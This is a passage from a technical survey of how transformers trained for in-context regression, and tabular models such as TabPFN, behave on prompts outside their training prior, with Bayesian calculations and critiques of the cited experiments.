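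Chen and colleagues trained models on clean 10-dimensional problems with up to 50 examples, then tested them on prompts that combined up to 100 examples with label noise of variance 0 or 1 and a shift of 0, 2 or 4 in every input coordinate. They compared an ordinary transformer, a set-based network like those of Ahuja and Lopez-Paz, and a transformer with the same positional encoding at every position.

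With unshifted inputs, the ordinary transformer and the set-based network performed much like least squares and ridge regression up to 50 examples. As the number of examples approached 100, the transformer got slightly worse, while the set-based network held steady. At an input shift of 2, the set-based network stopped learning from the examples, while the transformer stayed closer to least squares before getting worse on longer prompts. At a shift of 4, the transformer did worse than the set-based network at every length. The transformer with identical encodings did best overall and remained competitive with least squares and ridge regression under noise.

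Chen and colleagues conclude that invariance to the order of the examples is crucial outside the training distribution. Their evidence is good for prompt length, and it agrees with the experiments that remove the encodings. It is weaker for shifted inputs, where the set-based network again fails. Its error stays steady there only because it doesn't use its examples. The noise test is also weak evidence of which rule the models follow on long prompts, because the errors of least squares and ridge regression differ by only about 3 percent with 50 examples in 10 dimensions, excluding noise in the test label.

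### A query that follows a different function

A prompt without noise can also be misleading if its examples come from one weight vector and the correct answer to the query comes from another. Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2025) call this concept shift in *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*. Let β be the weights behind the examples and β̃ those behind the query's label. The ratio of lengths κ = ‖β̃‖/‖β‖ and the angle θ between the vectors describe the shift.

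For standard normal inputs and the best ridge penalty for unshifted data, a short calculation gives the error. Let a be the average share of β that the estimate recovers, which rises from 0 with no examples to 1 with unlimited ones. The estimate is a posterior mean, so its average squared length is also a times that of β. Expanding the squared distance between the estimate and β̃ then gives

$$\frac{\text{error}}{\|\beta\|^2}=\kappa^2+a\,(1-2\kappa\cos\theta)$$

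More examples raise a, so they help if κ cos θ is greater than 1/2 and hurt if it is smaller. Nguyen and colleagues find the same boundary differently, by comparing the errors for no data and infinite data in the limit of many dimensions. They describe it as a phase transition between weak and strong shift. The noise level affects how quickly a rises but does not move the boundary.

The boundary lies at half the original length if the weights shrink without changing direction, and at 60 degrees if they rotate without shrinking. At 90 degrees, always answering zero gives an error of 1 in these units, while using unlimited examples gives an error of 2. That error rises to 4 if the weights are reversed. The examples come from the wrong function, and a longer prompt makes the model fit that function more closely.

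Nguyen and colleagues tested this on an eight-layer transformer with 32-dimensional inputs, trained on about a million weight vectors with noisy labels. (They give the noise variance as 0.5 and the signal-to-noise ratio as 128, which agree only if 0.5 is the standard deviation.) The transformer's errors closely matched the theory for both shrunken and rotated weights, and grew with prompt length when the shift was strong.

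The examples and the query input have the same distribution as in training, although the result looks like a failure outside the prior. Only the answer used for scoring has changed, so no predictor could detect the shift from the prompt. The close match therefore confirms that the transformer performs ridge regression on familiar prompts, but gives no evidence of how it treats unfamiliar ones.

A second experiment does leave the training distribution. Half of the input features had ten times the variance of the rest, and only the weights on the high-variance features shrank. Ridge regression with an equal penalty on all weights fits high-variance features first, so its error under strong shift rises and then falls as it fits the unchanged features. Transformers trained on such uneven inputs did not show this pattern and closely followed ridge regression with a penalty proportional to each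 feature's variance. That is the Bayes penalty if low-variance features have correspondingly larger weights in training. Transformers trained on even inputs showed the rise and fall, but with much higher peaks than equal-penalty ridge regression. They had not seen uneven inputs in training, and their excess error is a departure from the rule they follow on familiar prompts, much like the plateau that Garg and colleagues found on skewed inputs.

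## Functions of a kind the prior did not contain

A model trained only on straight lines can at best predict a well-fitting line when the labels follow a curve. A model trained on several classes of function must also select among them, and the most erratic predictions in this literature occur on functions that fall between two classes.

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained transformers on mixtures of two function classes. They used the architecture of Garg and colleagues but trained it on about a billion noiseless prompts. They drew the function for each prompt from one of the two classes and never trained on combinations of them.

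### Sparse and dense weights

Both classes in the first pair are linear. Dense functions have 20 normally distributed weights. Sparse functions have two non-zero weights, in random positions, scaled so that the labels have the same typical size. A model that exploits this sparsity needs fewer examples. When Garg and colleagues trained a transformer on weight vectors with three non-zero entries, its error with 10 examples was 0.09, compared with about 0.5 for least squares.

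The model trained on an even mixture of dense and sparse linear functions did about as well on each class as a model trained on that class alone. Models trained on one class did much worse on the other class than the model trained on it. These two gaps have different causes, although Yadlowsky and colleagues treat both as failures outside the training distribution. Least squares treats all directions alike, so its expected error with 16 examples is 0.2 for any weight vector of average squared length 1, sparse or dense. A dense-trained model that computes least squares is therefore no worse on sparse functions than on dense ones, and it trails the sparse-trained model there only because it does not exploit sparsity. The sparse-trained model does badly on dense functions because its prior excludes them. The best choice of two non-zero weights captures on average only about 41 percent of a dense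 vector's squared length, so a Bayes predictor with this prior that assumes slight noise would keep an error of about 0.6 however long the prompt.

Yadlowsky and colleagues then varied the number of non-zero weights, giving the models 16 examples each time. The mixture-trained model did as well as the better specialist at every number tested. Its predictions were nearly identical to the sparse specialist's on very sparse functions and to the dense specialist's on dense ones. With about 3 to 7 non-zero weights, its predictions fell between those of the two specialists.

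Sixteen exact labels from a function with three or more non-zero weights rule out every function with two, so the exact posterior would put all its probability on the dense class. The model apparently doesn't use the labels that precisely. It behaves as though they were noisy and left the class uncertain, in which case averaging would be sensible. These functions are also inside the prior, since the dense class gives positive density to every weight vector, so the result doesn't show that a transformer can combine classes into something new.

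### A line plus a sinusoid

To test that, Yadlowsky and colleagues switched to one-dimensional functions from two classes with little in common, lines through the origin and sinusoids of the form b cos(2πωx) with random height b and frequency ω. They trained one model on lines, one on sinusoids and one on an even mixture, then tested them on weighted sums of a line and a sinusoid.

The mixture-trained model predicted well when the examples came from a pure line or sinusoid. It also made reasonable predictions when one component dominated a sum of the two, which it treated much like a function of the dominant class. When both components contributed substantially, its predictions became erratic and, in the paper's words, "not well-justified by the in-context examples". By contrast, when the model trained only on lines was given such a sum, its predictions approximated the line of best fit.

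This evidence consists of plotted curves for individual prompts, without average errors or a Bayesian reference. We can't judge whether the curves are really erratic without knowing what a predictor whose prior contains only lines and sinusoids should predict.

### What Bayes' rule does with half of each

Suppose the prior gives probability 1/2 to lines ax and 1/2 to sinusoids b cos(2πx), with a and b standard normal and the frequency fixed at 1. The true function is half of 2x plus half of 2 cos(2πx), or

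$$f(x)=x+\cos(2\pi x)$$

There are 20 examples with normally distributed inputs. To keep the arithmetic simple, let their sums of squares equal the expected values, 20 for x and 10 for the cosine, with no correlation between the two. The best line then leaves a total squared error of 10, and the best sinusoid leaves 20. If the predictor assumes noise of variance σ² in the labels, the odds in favour of the line are roughly

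$$\exp\!\left(\frac{20-10}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The table gives the exact odds, which include a small correction for how widely each class spreads its probability, and the resulting prediction.

| Assumed noise variance | Odds for the line | Prediction at x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 340 million to 1 | 0.99x |
| 1 | 105 to 1 | 0.94x + 0.01 cos(2πx) |
| 4 | 2.5 to 1 | 0.60x + 0.20 cos(2πx) |
| 10 | 1.2 to 1 | 0.37x + 0.22 cos(2πx) |

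A predictor that assumes little noise uses only the line and ignores the sinusoid. One that assumes a lot of noise averages the two classes but also shrinks both, so it never predicts their true sum. More examples raise the odds in favor of the line until the predictor uses only the line at any assumed noise level, and the squared error then stays at 0.5. *Learning Source Structure* (2026), which studies transformers that predict sequences, similarly predicts that a language model should keep having extra prediction error on text from outside its training family, however long the prompt is.

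If the sinusoid is √2 times as high, both classes fit equally well on average, and the class with most of the posterior weight varies from prompt to prompt, as in the coin example. With an assumed noise variance of 1, the odds are typically about 30 to 1 in favor of one class or the other, so each prediction would still be close to a clean line or a clean sinusoid.

The actual experiment, however, did not fix the frequency. A sinusoid can pass arbitrarily close to almost any finite set of points if its frequency is high enough. As the assumed noise shrinks to zero, the posterior therefore shifts toward ever higher frequencies, and the prediction between the examples becomes arbitrary. So erratic curves don't by themselves contradict Bayes' rule. But passing close to a few dozen examples would require an astronomically high frequency, so this limit isn't a plausible account of a trained network.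 At realistic noise levels, the Bayesian prediction follows one class or averages both, and the reported curves appear to do neither.

Transformers can weigh function classes properly when the prompt's function belongs to one of them. In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), a transformer trained on two families of functions closely tracks the Bayes predictor for the mixture. A harder version uses three families: linear functions, functions linear in the hyperbolic tangents of the inputs, and functions linear in x|x|. With more label noise, identifying the family takes more examples, but the transformer still comes close to a predictor that is given the family in advance. These comparisons measure errors, while *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) tests nested classes more strictly, by checking whether the class probabilities implied by a transformer's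 predictions match the exact posterior. Applying such a test to sums of a line and a sinusoid could show whether the model's class probabilities are wrong or only the curve it produces from them.

### Sinusoids at rare frequencies

The other test by Yadlowsky and colleagues uses rare functions from within one class. The training frequencies follow a Gamma(6, 1/6) distribution, which has a mean of 1 and a long upper tail. About 2 percent of draws exceed 2, and about one in 3,000 exceeds 3. Yadlowsky and colleagues estimate that roughly 100 training prompts had frequencies below 0.01 or above 5. The exact expectation is about 23, practically all above 5.

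The models predicted well at fairly rare frequencies but broke down as the frequencies became so rare that training had hardly included them. The Gamma distribution gives every positive frequency some density, and a few exact examples determine a sinusoid's amplitude and frequency, so Bayes' rule would recover the sinusoid at any frequency. The breakdown is a failure of the network's approximation near the edge of the sampled region, as with very large weights under a normal prior.

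High frequencies also require more precision. An error of 0.1 in reading an input is half a cycle at a frequency of 5, enough to confuse a peak with a trough, but only a tenth of a cycle at a frequency of 1. A network could have learned a general procedure for fitting sinusoids and still fail at high frequencies because it executes the procedure too imprecisely. One can't tell from the plotted curves whether the network failed this way or never learned a general procedure.

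### Fitting the training class to foreign labels

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, describe more orderly behaviour. They trained separate transformers on three classes of function with 20-dimensional inputs: linear functions, weighted sums of the squared inputs, and two-layer ReLU networks (small neural networks whose hidden units output max(0, z)). They tested each transformer on all three classes. For comparison, they used gradient descent to fit an ordinary model from the transformer's training class to the prompt's examples.

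As the prompts grew longer, each transformer's error on a function class it wasn't trained on approached the error of a model from its training class fitted to the same examples. For example, a transformer trained on linear functions did about as badly on quadratic functions as a linear function fitted to the same examples. The error of the transformers trained on linear and quadratic functions also peaked at exactly 20 examples, which is the double descent that appears when least squares fits noise.

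This peak occurs because the labels behave like pure noise for a linear model, and least squares fits them anyway. A normally distributed input is uncorrelated with its own square, so the best linear fit to a weighted sum of squares is zero. With 40 examples, the squared error of least squares is roughly twice that of always answering zero. The transformer's poor result is therefore evidence that it continues to run its usual fitting procedure on labels that no linear function explains. However, this experiment, like the one with noisy labels, compares only average errors.

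Transformers trained on more linear weight vectors, up to a million, did no better on quadratic functions or ReLU networks. This is unsurprising, since the added functions were also linear.

In a related experiment, Wang and colleagues tested new codes separately from new functions. The model had to estimate a linear function's value, round it, and output the arbitrary vector, or code, that represented that value in the prompt. After training on enough different codes, a transformer could use codes it had never seen. When a quadratic function replaced the linear one, training on more codes did not help, even though the correct code usually appeared somewhere in the prompt. The model had learned to look up new codes, but it still needed a familiar function to identify which example's code to copy.

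### How the examples select a class

Wang and colleagues also trained a transformer on all three classes and tested it on four others: square roots, cubes, sums of a linear and a quadratic function, and networks with smooth sigmoid units. (They take the square roots of normally distributed inputs and don't explain how they handle the negative ones.) On each new class, the transformer's error was comparable to that of the best single-class model, which was always the one trained on ReLU networks. They conclude that in-context learning favors the training class with the lowest error on the new function.

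Their theory replaces these classes with M clusters of linear functions. The weights in cluster m are normal around a centre w_m with variance σ_w², the inputs are normal around a mean that also varies by cluster, and the labels have noise of variance σ_y². The Bayes predictor averages the clusters' estimates. After seeing the prompt, it multiplies the prior odds between two clusters α and β by

$$\exp(\Psi_\mu+\Psi_w)$$

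The first term compares how close the prompt's inputs are to each cluster's typical inputs, and the second compares how well the clusters explain the labels. Wang and colleagues state a theorem that the second term favours the centre with the lower mean squared error on the examples.

Almost no prompt can satisfy the theorem's assumptions, although they are called mild in its proof. One assumption requires each example's matrix xxᵀ to have no eigenvalue below 1. This matrix has rank one, so in more than one dimension its smallest eigenvalue is always 0. In one dimension, this assumption and a second one together allow only inputs of 1 or −1.

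The conclusion survives without the impossible assumption. If the T example inputs have mean square 1 in every direction, a direct calculation gives

$$\Psi_w=\frac{T\,\Delta}{2\,(\sigma_y^2+T\sigma_w^2)}$$

where Δ is the amount by which β's mean squared error exceeds α's. With σ_w = 0, this is the same comparison that decided between the line and the sinusoid. With a positive σ_w, the odds level off as the prompt grows, because each cluster contains functions at every distance from its centre and can adapt to the examples.

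The theory describes Bayes' rule correctly in this setting, but it doesn't establish that transformers follow the rule. The paper's numerical check evaluates the exact formula instead of running a trained network, and it uses only linear clusters.

Low error on the examples also can't fully explain the model's predictions. Given 16 exact labels from a sparse function in 20 dimensions, the dense class fits perfectly too, but the mixture-trained model of Yadlowsky and colleagues predicts like the sparse specialist. Bayes' rule explains this choice, because the dense class spreads its probability over more label patterns than the sparse class and so gives less to the observed one.

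### Whether the two accounts conflict

Wang and colleagues remark that the earlier paper didn't examine how the models behave on unfamiliar functions, and propose that the models use functions from the training class. The papers agree on models trained on a single class. The line-only model drew a line of best fit through a line-plus-sinusoid, which is the behavior Wang and colleagues describe.

The studies by Wang and colleagues and by Yadlowsky and colleagues differ on models trained on several classes, and distance from the prior explains only part of the difference. Quadratic functions are further from any linear function than the line-plus-sinusoid is from the nearest line, yet the linear-trained models responded to them in an orderly way. A better explanation is whether one training class fits the new function clearly better than the others. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, ReLU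 networks performed best on all four new functions, so a model that selected that class would do well without combining classes. Yadlowsky and colleagues chose sums that neither class fits well, and small errors in weighing the classes would affect the prediction most for such functions.

The choice of measurement makes the contrast look sharper. A plot of a linear fit to 20 quadratic labels would look erratic, even though a definite rule produces the fit. Conversely, an average over many prompts can hide individual curves that match no class. Neither paper makes the comparison needed to settle the question, which is between a mixture-trained model's predictions and those of each fitted class and of their Bayesian average, prompt by prompt, as the weights in the sum change.

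### From ReLU networks to lines

The advantage of ReLU networks had already appeared in the first experiments of Garg and colleagues, who report the most successful transfer to a new class. They trained a transformer on networks of the form

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{100}\alpha_i\max(0,\;w_i\cdot x)$$

with standard normal w_i and with α_i normal of variance 2/100, then tested it on linear functions. The table compares its normalised error with that of a two-layer network fitted to the same examples by gradient descent. The last column is a calculation explained below.

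| Examples | Transformer | Network fitted by gradient descent | Ridge regression, penalty 7.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.008 |

The transformer learns lines even though it never trained on any. It learns them more slowly than least squares, which is designed for lines and has no error at any of these lengths.

Strictly speaking, though, linear functions are not outside this prior. Two hidden units are enough to make one, because

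$$v\cdot x=\max(0,\;v\cdot x)-\max(0,\;-v\cdot x)$$

and the other 98 units can have α_i = 0. The prior gives positive density to these parameters, although a random draw will never hit them exactly.

The typical draw is also much closer to a linear function than the name "neural network" suggests. Since max(0, z) equals z/2 + |z|/2, each network is the sum of a linear function and an even function, one that is unchanged when x becomes −x. On average, the linear part accounts for 50 percent of the mean squared label, a constant offset for 32 percent, and curvature for only 18 percent. Most of what the transformer learned to do in training was therefore linear regression. With 100 examples, its error on ReLU networks is 0.17, about what a perfect linear fit with an intercept would leave.

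This suggests a rough estimate of how the Bayes predictor for the training prior would handle a linear function. With at most 100 examples in 20 dimensions, the curved part of a random network is nearly unpredictable from one input to the next, so the predictor has to treat it much like noise. The curved part has variance of about 3.63, and each weight of the linear part has variance 0.5, so the predictor should resemble ridge regression with a penalty of 3.63/0.5, or about 7.3. On noiseless linear functions, this penalty shrinks the weights unnecessarily, and the resulting errors are close to the transformer's at all three prompt lengths.

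By this estimate, the transfer needs no ability beyond the training prior. The model learns lines slowly because its predictions still allow for curvature that lines don't have. Yadlowsky and colleagues also found that a transformer trained on ReLU networks improves on linear functions as the examples accumulate, and suggest that ReLU networks can approximate lines locally. The decomposition is a stronger argument, because the linear part extends over the whole input space.

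A broad prior leaves fewer functions outside it, which also helps explain why the ReLU-trained model did best on all four of Wang and colleagues' new function classes. That model can fit a linear trend and a constant offset together, which their linear class cannot do because its functions pass through the origin. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* uses this idea more formally. It treats the transformer as an approximate posterior mean under a prior that covers tasks of varying difficulty, and proves that the transformer can adapt to the unknown smoothness of each function, even under certain shifts from the training distribution.

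### Training on one combination

If transformers do poorly on sums of familiar functions because their training never included a sum, adding a few sums to the training data might fix the problem. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, using multiples of sin x, cos x, sin 2x and cos 2x. They trained one transformer on these four classes and multiples of sin 3x, and another on the same four classes and sums of sin x and sin 2x with random amplitudes. Both were therefore trained on five classes and the same amount of data. The errors below are averages for prompts with about 30 to 40 examples.

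| Test function | Trained on single sinusoids | Also trained on sin x + sin 2x | Random guess within the function's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| sin 2x | 0.00003 | 0.00007 | 0.04 |
| sin x + cos x | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.09 |
| sin x + cos 2x | 0.061 | 0.0002 | 0.09 |
| All four together | 0.18 | 0.0007 | 0.36 |

The first model failed on most sums, in agreement with Yadlowsky and colleagues. It did comparatively well on sin x + cos x, which is a single sinusoid of the same frequency with a shifted phase. Training on one kind of sum, sin x + sin 2x, reduced the error on sin x + cos 2x about 270-fold. The model trained this way could even add all four components, although it had never seen more than two together. It must therefore have learned a fairly general way of adding components.

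These failures are hard to reconcile with the results of Kwon and colleagues, who tested nearly the same ability and found low error on sums of cosines without training on any sums. The two groups used different base functions, but their experiments don't show whether this or another difference in design explains the conflicting results. It is therefore too early to conclude that transformers cannot learn to add functions from separate examples of each.

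Zhang, Wang and colleagues report a similar but weaker benefit for products. With 21 to 30 examples, the average error fell from 0.021 to 0.003 when training included four kinds of product. One reported error casts doubt on this part of the experiment. The product of sin x and cos x is half of sin 2x, which the model trained on single sinusoids fits almost perfectly, yet its reported error on this product is 0.027, more than half that of random guessing. Either the tested products differ from the stated definition, or their amplitudes were unusual enough to cause the error.

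Compositions, which feed the output of one function into another, were harder still. The paper also tested compositions on LLaMA-3, a pretrained language model, and found the same pattern. The model struggled with compositions when fine-tuned only on the separate functions, but learned new ones from examples in the prompt once its fine-tuning data included a few other compositions.

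## Tabular predictors trained on synthetic priors

In the experiments described so far, the people who chose the test functions also knew the prior. People now also apply in-context regressors to real data that no one drew from a prior. For example, *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) applies TabPFN, a transformer trained only on simulated tables, to explosives and similar materials.

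### From simulated problems to real tables

Müller and colleagues proposed this kind of model in 2022 and called it a prior-data fitted network. Nagler (2023), in *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, describes the method, which follows the training loop for in-context regression, except that each prompt is a table simulated from a data-generating process φ in the prior. The network outputs a probability for each possible label, and training maximises the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct one. The best possible output is the posterior predictive distribution,

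$$\pi(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\phi)\,p(\phi\mid D)\,d\phi$$

where D stands for the labelled rows. For numerical labels, the mean of this distribution is the Bayes predictor. Users then supply their own labelled rows and get predictions without retraining. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) notes that this works well to the extent that the user's table resembles those drawn from the prior.

Hollmann and colleagues built the first TabPFN in 2022, for classification only. According to *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), its prior mixed random neural networks with structural causal models, in which each variable depends on its causes plus noise. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report from TabPFN's developer, Prior Labs, a more recent version generates each table by drawing a random graph of causes and effects, computing every variable in causal order using randomly chosen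 functions, and picking some variables as columns and one as the label.

The current version, described in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), largely keeps this prior but adds more realistic tables with many columns, categories that take many values, and test rows from a different group than the training rows. The model has 220 million parameters, about 23 times as many as Garg and colleagues' transformer. Its stated limits are a million rows and 6,000 columns.

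Nobody can compute the exact posterior for such a prior or check whether a given real table lies in its support. On real data, researchers can therefore rarely tell whether a model has collapsed toward the prior or failed erratically. They can only measure its error and compare it with that of other methods.

### Why more rows reduce variance but can leave bias

In line with the earlier results on wrong priors, Nagler proves that, under certain conditions, the exact posterior predictive distribution approaches the distribution nearest to the true one that the prior allows. He notes that the theorem doesn't cover the trained network. The original TabPFN was trained on tables of 1 to 1,023 rows, and nothing forces it to follow Bayes' rule on longer ones. Its predictions still kept improving on longer tables.

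To explain this, Nagler treats the trained network as a fixed function of the data and splits its error into two parts:

$$\text{prediction}-\text{truth}=\underbrace{(\text{prediction}-\text{average prediction})}_{\text{variance}}+\underbrace{(\text{average prediction}-\text{truth})}_{\text{bias}}$$

The average is over all tables of n rows that the true distribution could produce. The variance part comes from which rows happened to be in the table.

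This part shrinks as the number of rows n grows if no single row affects the prediction much. Suppose replacing one row changes the prediction by at most L/n. The rows are independent, so the squares of their effects add up to about n × (L/n)² = L²/n, and the typical deviation falls as 1/√n. Softmax attention has this property when the inputs and parameters are bounded, because the match scores then differ by at most a fixed amount and each row's share of the attention is at most a constant divided by n. Nagler proves the result for one layer with any bounded parameter values, including those of an untrained network.

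Bias doesn't necessarily shrink as the number of examples grows. Suppose the true function is x², the inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, and the label noise has variance 1. If a method predicts the value at x = 0 by averaging the labels of all examples within 0.5 of it, its average prediction is 0.083 instead of 0, however many examples there are. Averaging only examples within 0.1 reduces this bias to 0.003 but uses a fifth as many examples.

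| Examples | Squared error, window 0.5 | Squared error, window 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| 100,000 | 0.007 | 0.0001 |

A window tuned on tables of 1,000 rows would be far too wide for 100,000 rows. A prior-data fitted network has a similar problem, because training tunes its parameters for tables of limited size and then fixes them.

Nagler proves that bias can vanish for a rich class of functions only if the predictions become local, depending in the limit only on rows close to the query. If two functions agree near the query but differ elsewhere, a predictor whose bias vanishes must approach the same answer for both, so the labels of distant rows can't affect the limit. When attention scores are bounded, softmax always leaves distant rows some influence, so the transformer's bias probably does not vanish.

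This argument requires a rich class of functions. Least squares uses distant examples and still has no bias on linear functions, because two different linear functions can't agree throughout a neighbourhood of the query. Locality matters when the true function could have almost any shape, as is usual with real tables. Locality alone doesn't remove bias, since a predictor that always gives the same answer also ignores distant rows.

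To test the theory, Nagler simulated 500 data sets with five normally distributed inputs and a yes-or-no label whose probability followed a sine wave. The original TabPFN's variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of rows, but its bias stopped falling at about 1,000 rows. He then gave the network only the rows nearest to each query, using a formula that keeps 60 of 10,000 rows when there are five inputs. The bias then continued to fall beyond 1,000 rows, though the variance was slightly higher.

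This experiment mainly tests tables longer than those used in training. TabPFN's prior is so broad that Nagler calls it essentially nonparametric, so a sine wave may well be inside its support. Nagler's theory also doesn't directly cover newer versions. Prior Labs report that TabPFN-3 rescales its attention scores according to the table's length. If the factor were the logarithm of the number of rows, n, for example, a row scoring 1 higher than another would get n times as much weight, and attention could become more local as the table grows.

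### A small tabular model outside its training range

*Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* includes a 10-dimensional experiment modelled on the neural-network part of TabPFN's prior. Naim, Bolte and Asher trained their own 12-layer transformer, not TabPFN, on noiseless labels from random ReLU networks with 100 hidden units and no constant terms. Each prompt had up to 100 examples. Accuracy fell as the labels or the input range grew.

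| Change | Error as a share of always answering zero |
|---|---|
| None | 0.23 |
| Labels × 10 | 0.79 |
| Input range × 3 | 0.77 |

When the input range was more than three times as wide as the original, the error stayed close to that of always predicting zero. When only the query moved away from 40 ordinary examples, the predictions levelled off, as in the smaller models, at values that depended on the direction in which the query moved.

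Both shifts in the table are only changes of units. A ReLU network without constant terms satisfies f(cx) = c·f(x) for any positive c. Tripling every input therefore triples the labels, and dividing both by three gives back an ordinary training prompt, so the widened range doesn't expose the model to new function shapes. The model's failure is still real, since least squares would handle a change of units, but a tabular system can avoid it by rescaling each table before passing it to the network.

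### What standardising removes

Standardising a column means subtracting its mean m and dividing by its standard deviation s, both computed from the labelled rows. If one standardises the labels too and converts the answer back to the original units, the whole procedure is

$$\hat y=m_y+s_y\;g\!\left(\frac{X-m_x}{s_x},\;\frac{y-m_y}{s_y},\;\frac{x_{\mathrm{query}}-m_x}{s_x}\right)$$

where g is the network. As with the label-normalised line models, this guarantees scale equivariance but not accuracy.

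TabPFN-3.5 standardises each input column and also gives the network each value's rank among the column's labelled rows. These ranks don't change under increasing transformations, such as taking the logarithm. They also keep ordinary values distinguishable when a few huge ones inflate the standard deviation. For numerical labels, the network predicts probabilities over fixed bins, which can only work for tables in different units if the labels are first put on a common scale.

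The table shows what standardising would do to changes discussed in earlier sections, assuming a linear true function.

| Change from training | After standardising inputs and labels |
|---|---|
| All inputs or all weights tripled | Disappears |
| Every input moved by the same amount | Disappears, since it only adds a constant to the labels |
| Uncorrelated inputs with unequal variances | Becomes a difference in the sizes of the weights |
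| Correlated inputs | Remains |
| Query far from the examples | Remains, measured in standard deviations |
| Query follows a different function than the examples | Remains |

The models of Ahuja and Lopez-Paz stopped learning from the examples under a "severe" shift. That shift is of the second kind, so standardising would have turned the shifted prompts into ordinary ones. For nonlinear functions, however, rescaling can turn a change in the inputs into a change in the function. For instance, a sine wave observed over three times the usual range becomes a sine wave with three times the frequency.

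A query outside the range of the labelled rows is still a problem. If a temperature column has a mean of 15 degrees and a standard deviation of 3, a query at 30 degrees is standardised to 5 and one at 60 degrees to 15. If both are above every labelled value, a rank transform gives them the same highest rank, so only the standardised values distinguish them.

### Labels beyond the observed range

The way the training tables are split affects how a model handles such queries. In *From Tables to Time*, Hoo, Müller and colleagues (2025) applied TabPFN-v2 to time series and found that it had trouble continuing a trend beyond the observed range of values; its predictions stayed within or close to that range. They attribute this to pretraining, which splits each simulated table at random into labelled rows and queries. With 100 labelled rows and continuous labels, a random query's label falls outside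 the range of the labelled rows only about 2 percent of the time, and usually not far outside. Training therefore rarely requires predictions beyond the observed range, even if the prior contains many functions with trends.

Poor extrapolation beyond the training range has been called a structural limitation of TabPFN, but later versions do better. *TabularMath* (2026) tests nine tabular methods on tables from 100 families of school mathematics problems. TabPFN v2.5 has a median R² of 0.999 on a random split and 0.76 on answers beyond the training range. The other eight methods all have negative medians on the second split, which means they do worse than always predicting the mean of the test answers. They include tree ensembles, which can't predict anything above the largest training label.

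TabPFN v2.5 therefore extrapolates trends, but only approximately, which is much easier than recovering the rules behind them. It gives the exact answer to only 7.8 percent of the queries beyond the training range, about 32 percentage points less than on the random split, and to none in 70 of the 100 families.

TabPFN-3's training includes tasks that require predictions outside the range of the labelled rows. Prior Labs says this lets the model extrapolate, and illustrates the claim with a simple example. If that is right, the model's ability to extrapolate depends at least partly on its training tasks.

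### Drift and groups in the prior

A prior can also include functions that change over time. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr et al., 2024) generates such tables with two structural causal models. The first produces the rows, and the second changes the first's parameters over time. For example, if the slope of a line was 1, 2 and 3 in three successive years, a predictor whose prior allows only constant slopes would estimate a slope of about 2 for the fourth year, while one whose prior makes steady change likely would estimate about 4.

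This prior exposes the network to drift during training, but that helps only with kinds of drift that the second model generates often enough. A sudden change after the last labelled row remains a problem, because the table contains no sign of it. Prior Labs later added time-dependent causal models to the TabPFN-3 prior as well.

*What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?* (2025) concludes that the original TabPFN will probably do quite well even outside its intended domain, but cautions that its analysis applies to only one trained network. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence, from 142 real data sets, on how these predictors perform when the test rows differ from the labelled ones. Some of the data sets have random splits. Others have temporal splits, where the test rows come later than the training rows, or grouped splits, where the test rows come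 from a group that is absent from the training rows, such as a different hospital.

Tabular models used without retraining, including TabPFN-2.6, were significantly better than all conventional methods on half the data sets, and at least one of them matched the best conventional method on another 20 percent. They did best on small tables with random splits and fell behind tuned conventional models on grouped, temporal and large tables.

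Table size explains much of the temporal result. Fifty-seven percent of the temporal data sets have more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8 percent of the others. When Purucker and colleagues accounted for size and other properties together, only grouped splits and more than 100,000 rows still predicted a significantly worse rank. The conventional methods face the same shift, so these comparisons don't measure how much it harms any one model.

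The grouped result also depends on how the benchmark prepares the data. It removes the column that identifies the group from some data sets and replaces it with a summary of the group in others. TabPFN-2.6 improved substantially without these steps. The benchmark is not fully independent, since several of its authors work at Prior Labs and some helped build the models it compares.

Prior Labs report that TabPFN-3.5, whose prior puts more emphasis on grouped data, matches the best conventional methods on grouped and temporal tables of up to 100,000 rows. They gave the TabPFN models the group identifier on some of the grouped data sets. When larger tables are included, tuned feed-forward networks trained separately on each table do better than TabPFN-3.5 on both grouped and temporal splits.

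It is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the new prior, because TabPFN-3.5 also doubled the network's width and added the rank encoding in the same release. *Shaping the Prior* (2026) makes the same point about TabPFN v2, which changed the prior and the architecture together.

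## What the failures show about Bayesian accounts

Prior Labs changes how TabPFN predicts by changing its prior, which makes sense if the trained network performs something like Bayesian inference. Researchers use that description to make at least three different claims, and a failure outside the training prior can be evidence against one of them but not the others.

### Three claims about the same network

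The most modest claim is only that the model's predictions are close to the Bayes predictor's on prompts like those in training. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* proves and measures only this claim, although its title suggests a stronger one. It bounds the average squared difference between the two predictions on the training distribution. In its experiments, this gap generally shrinks with more training prompts and with longer ones. The paper also works out the weights implied by the transformer's answers, and these agree with the Bayesian weights. *Learning Source Structure* explicitly uses the Bayes predictor as a reference for testing a network, without assuming that the network works that way.

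The approximation claim adds that the network approximates Bayesian inference because training fits it to the map from prompts to posterior predictions, and that the approximation is accurate where training supplied examples. Müller and colleagues (2022) built prior-data fitted networks on this idea. It is usually called amortised inference, because the lengthy computation happens once, in training, and each new data set then needs only a single run of the network. Reuter and colleagues trained networks to produce samples from whole posteriors and compared them with samples from slow standard methods. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), the networks often stayed close to the Bayesian baseline even when the test data differed from the training data.

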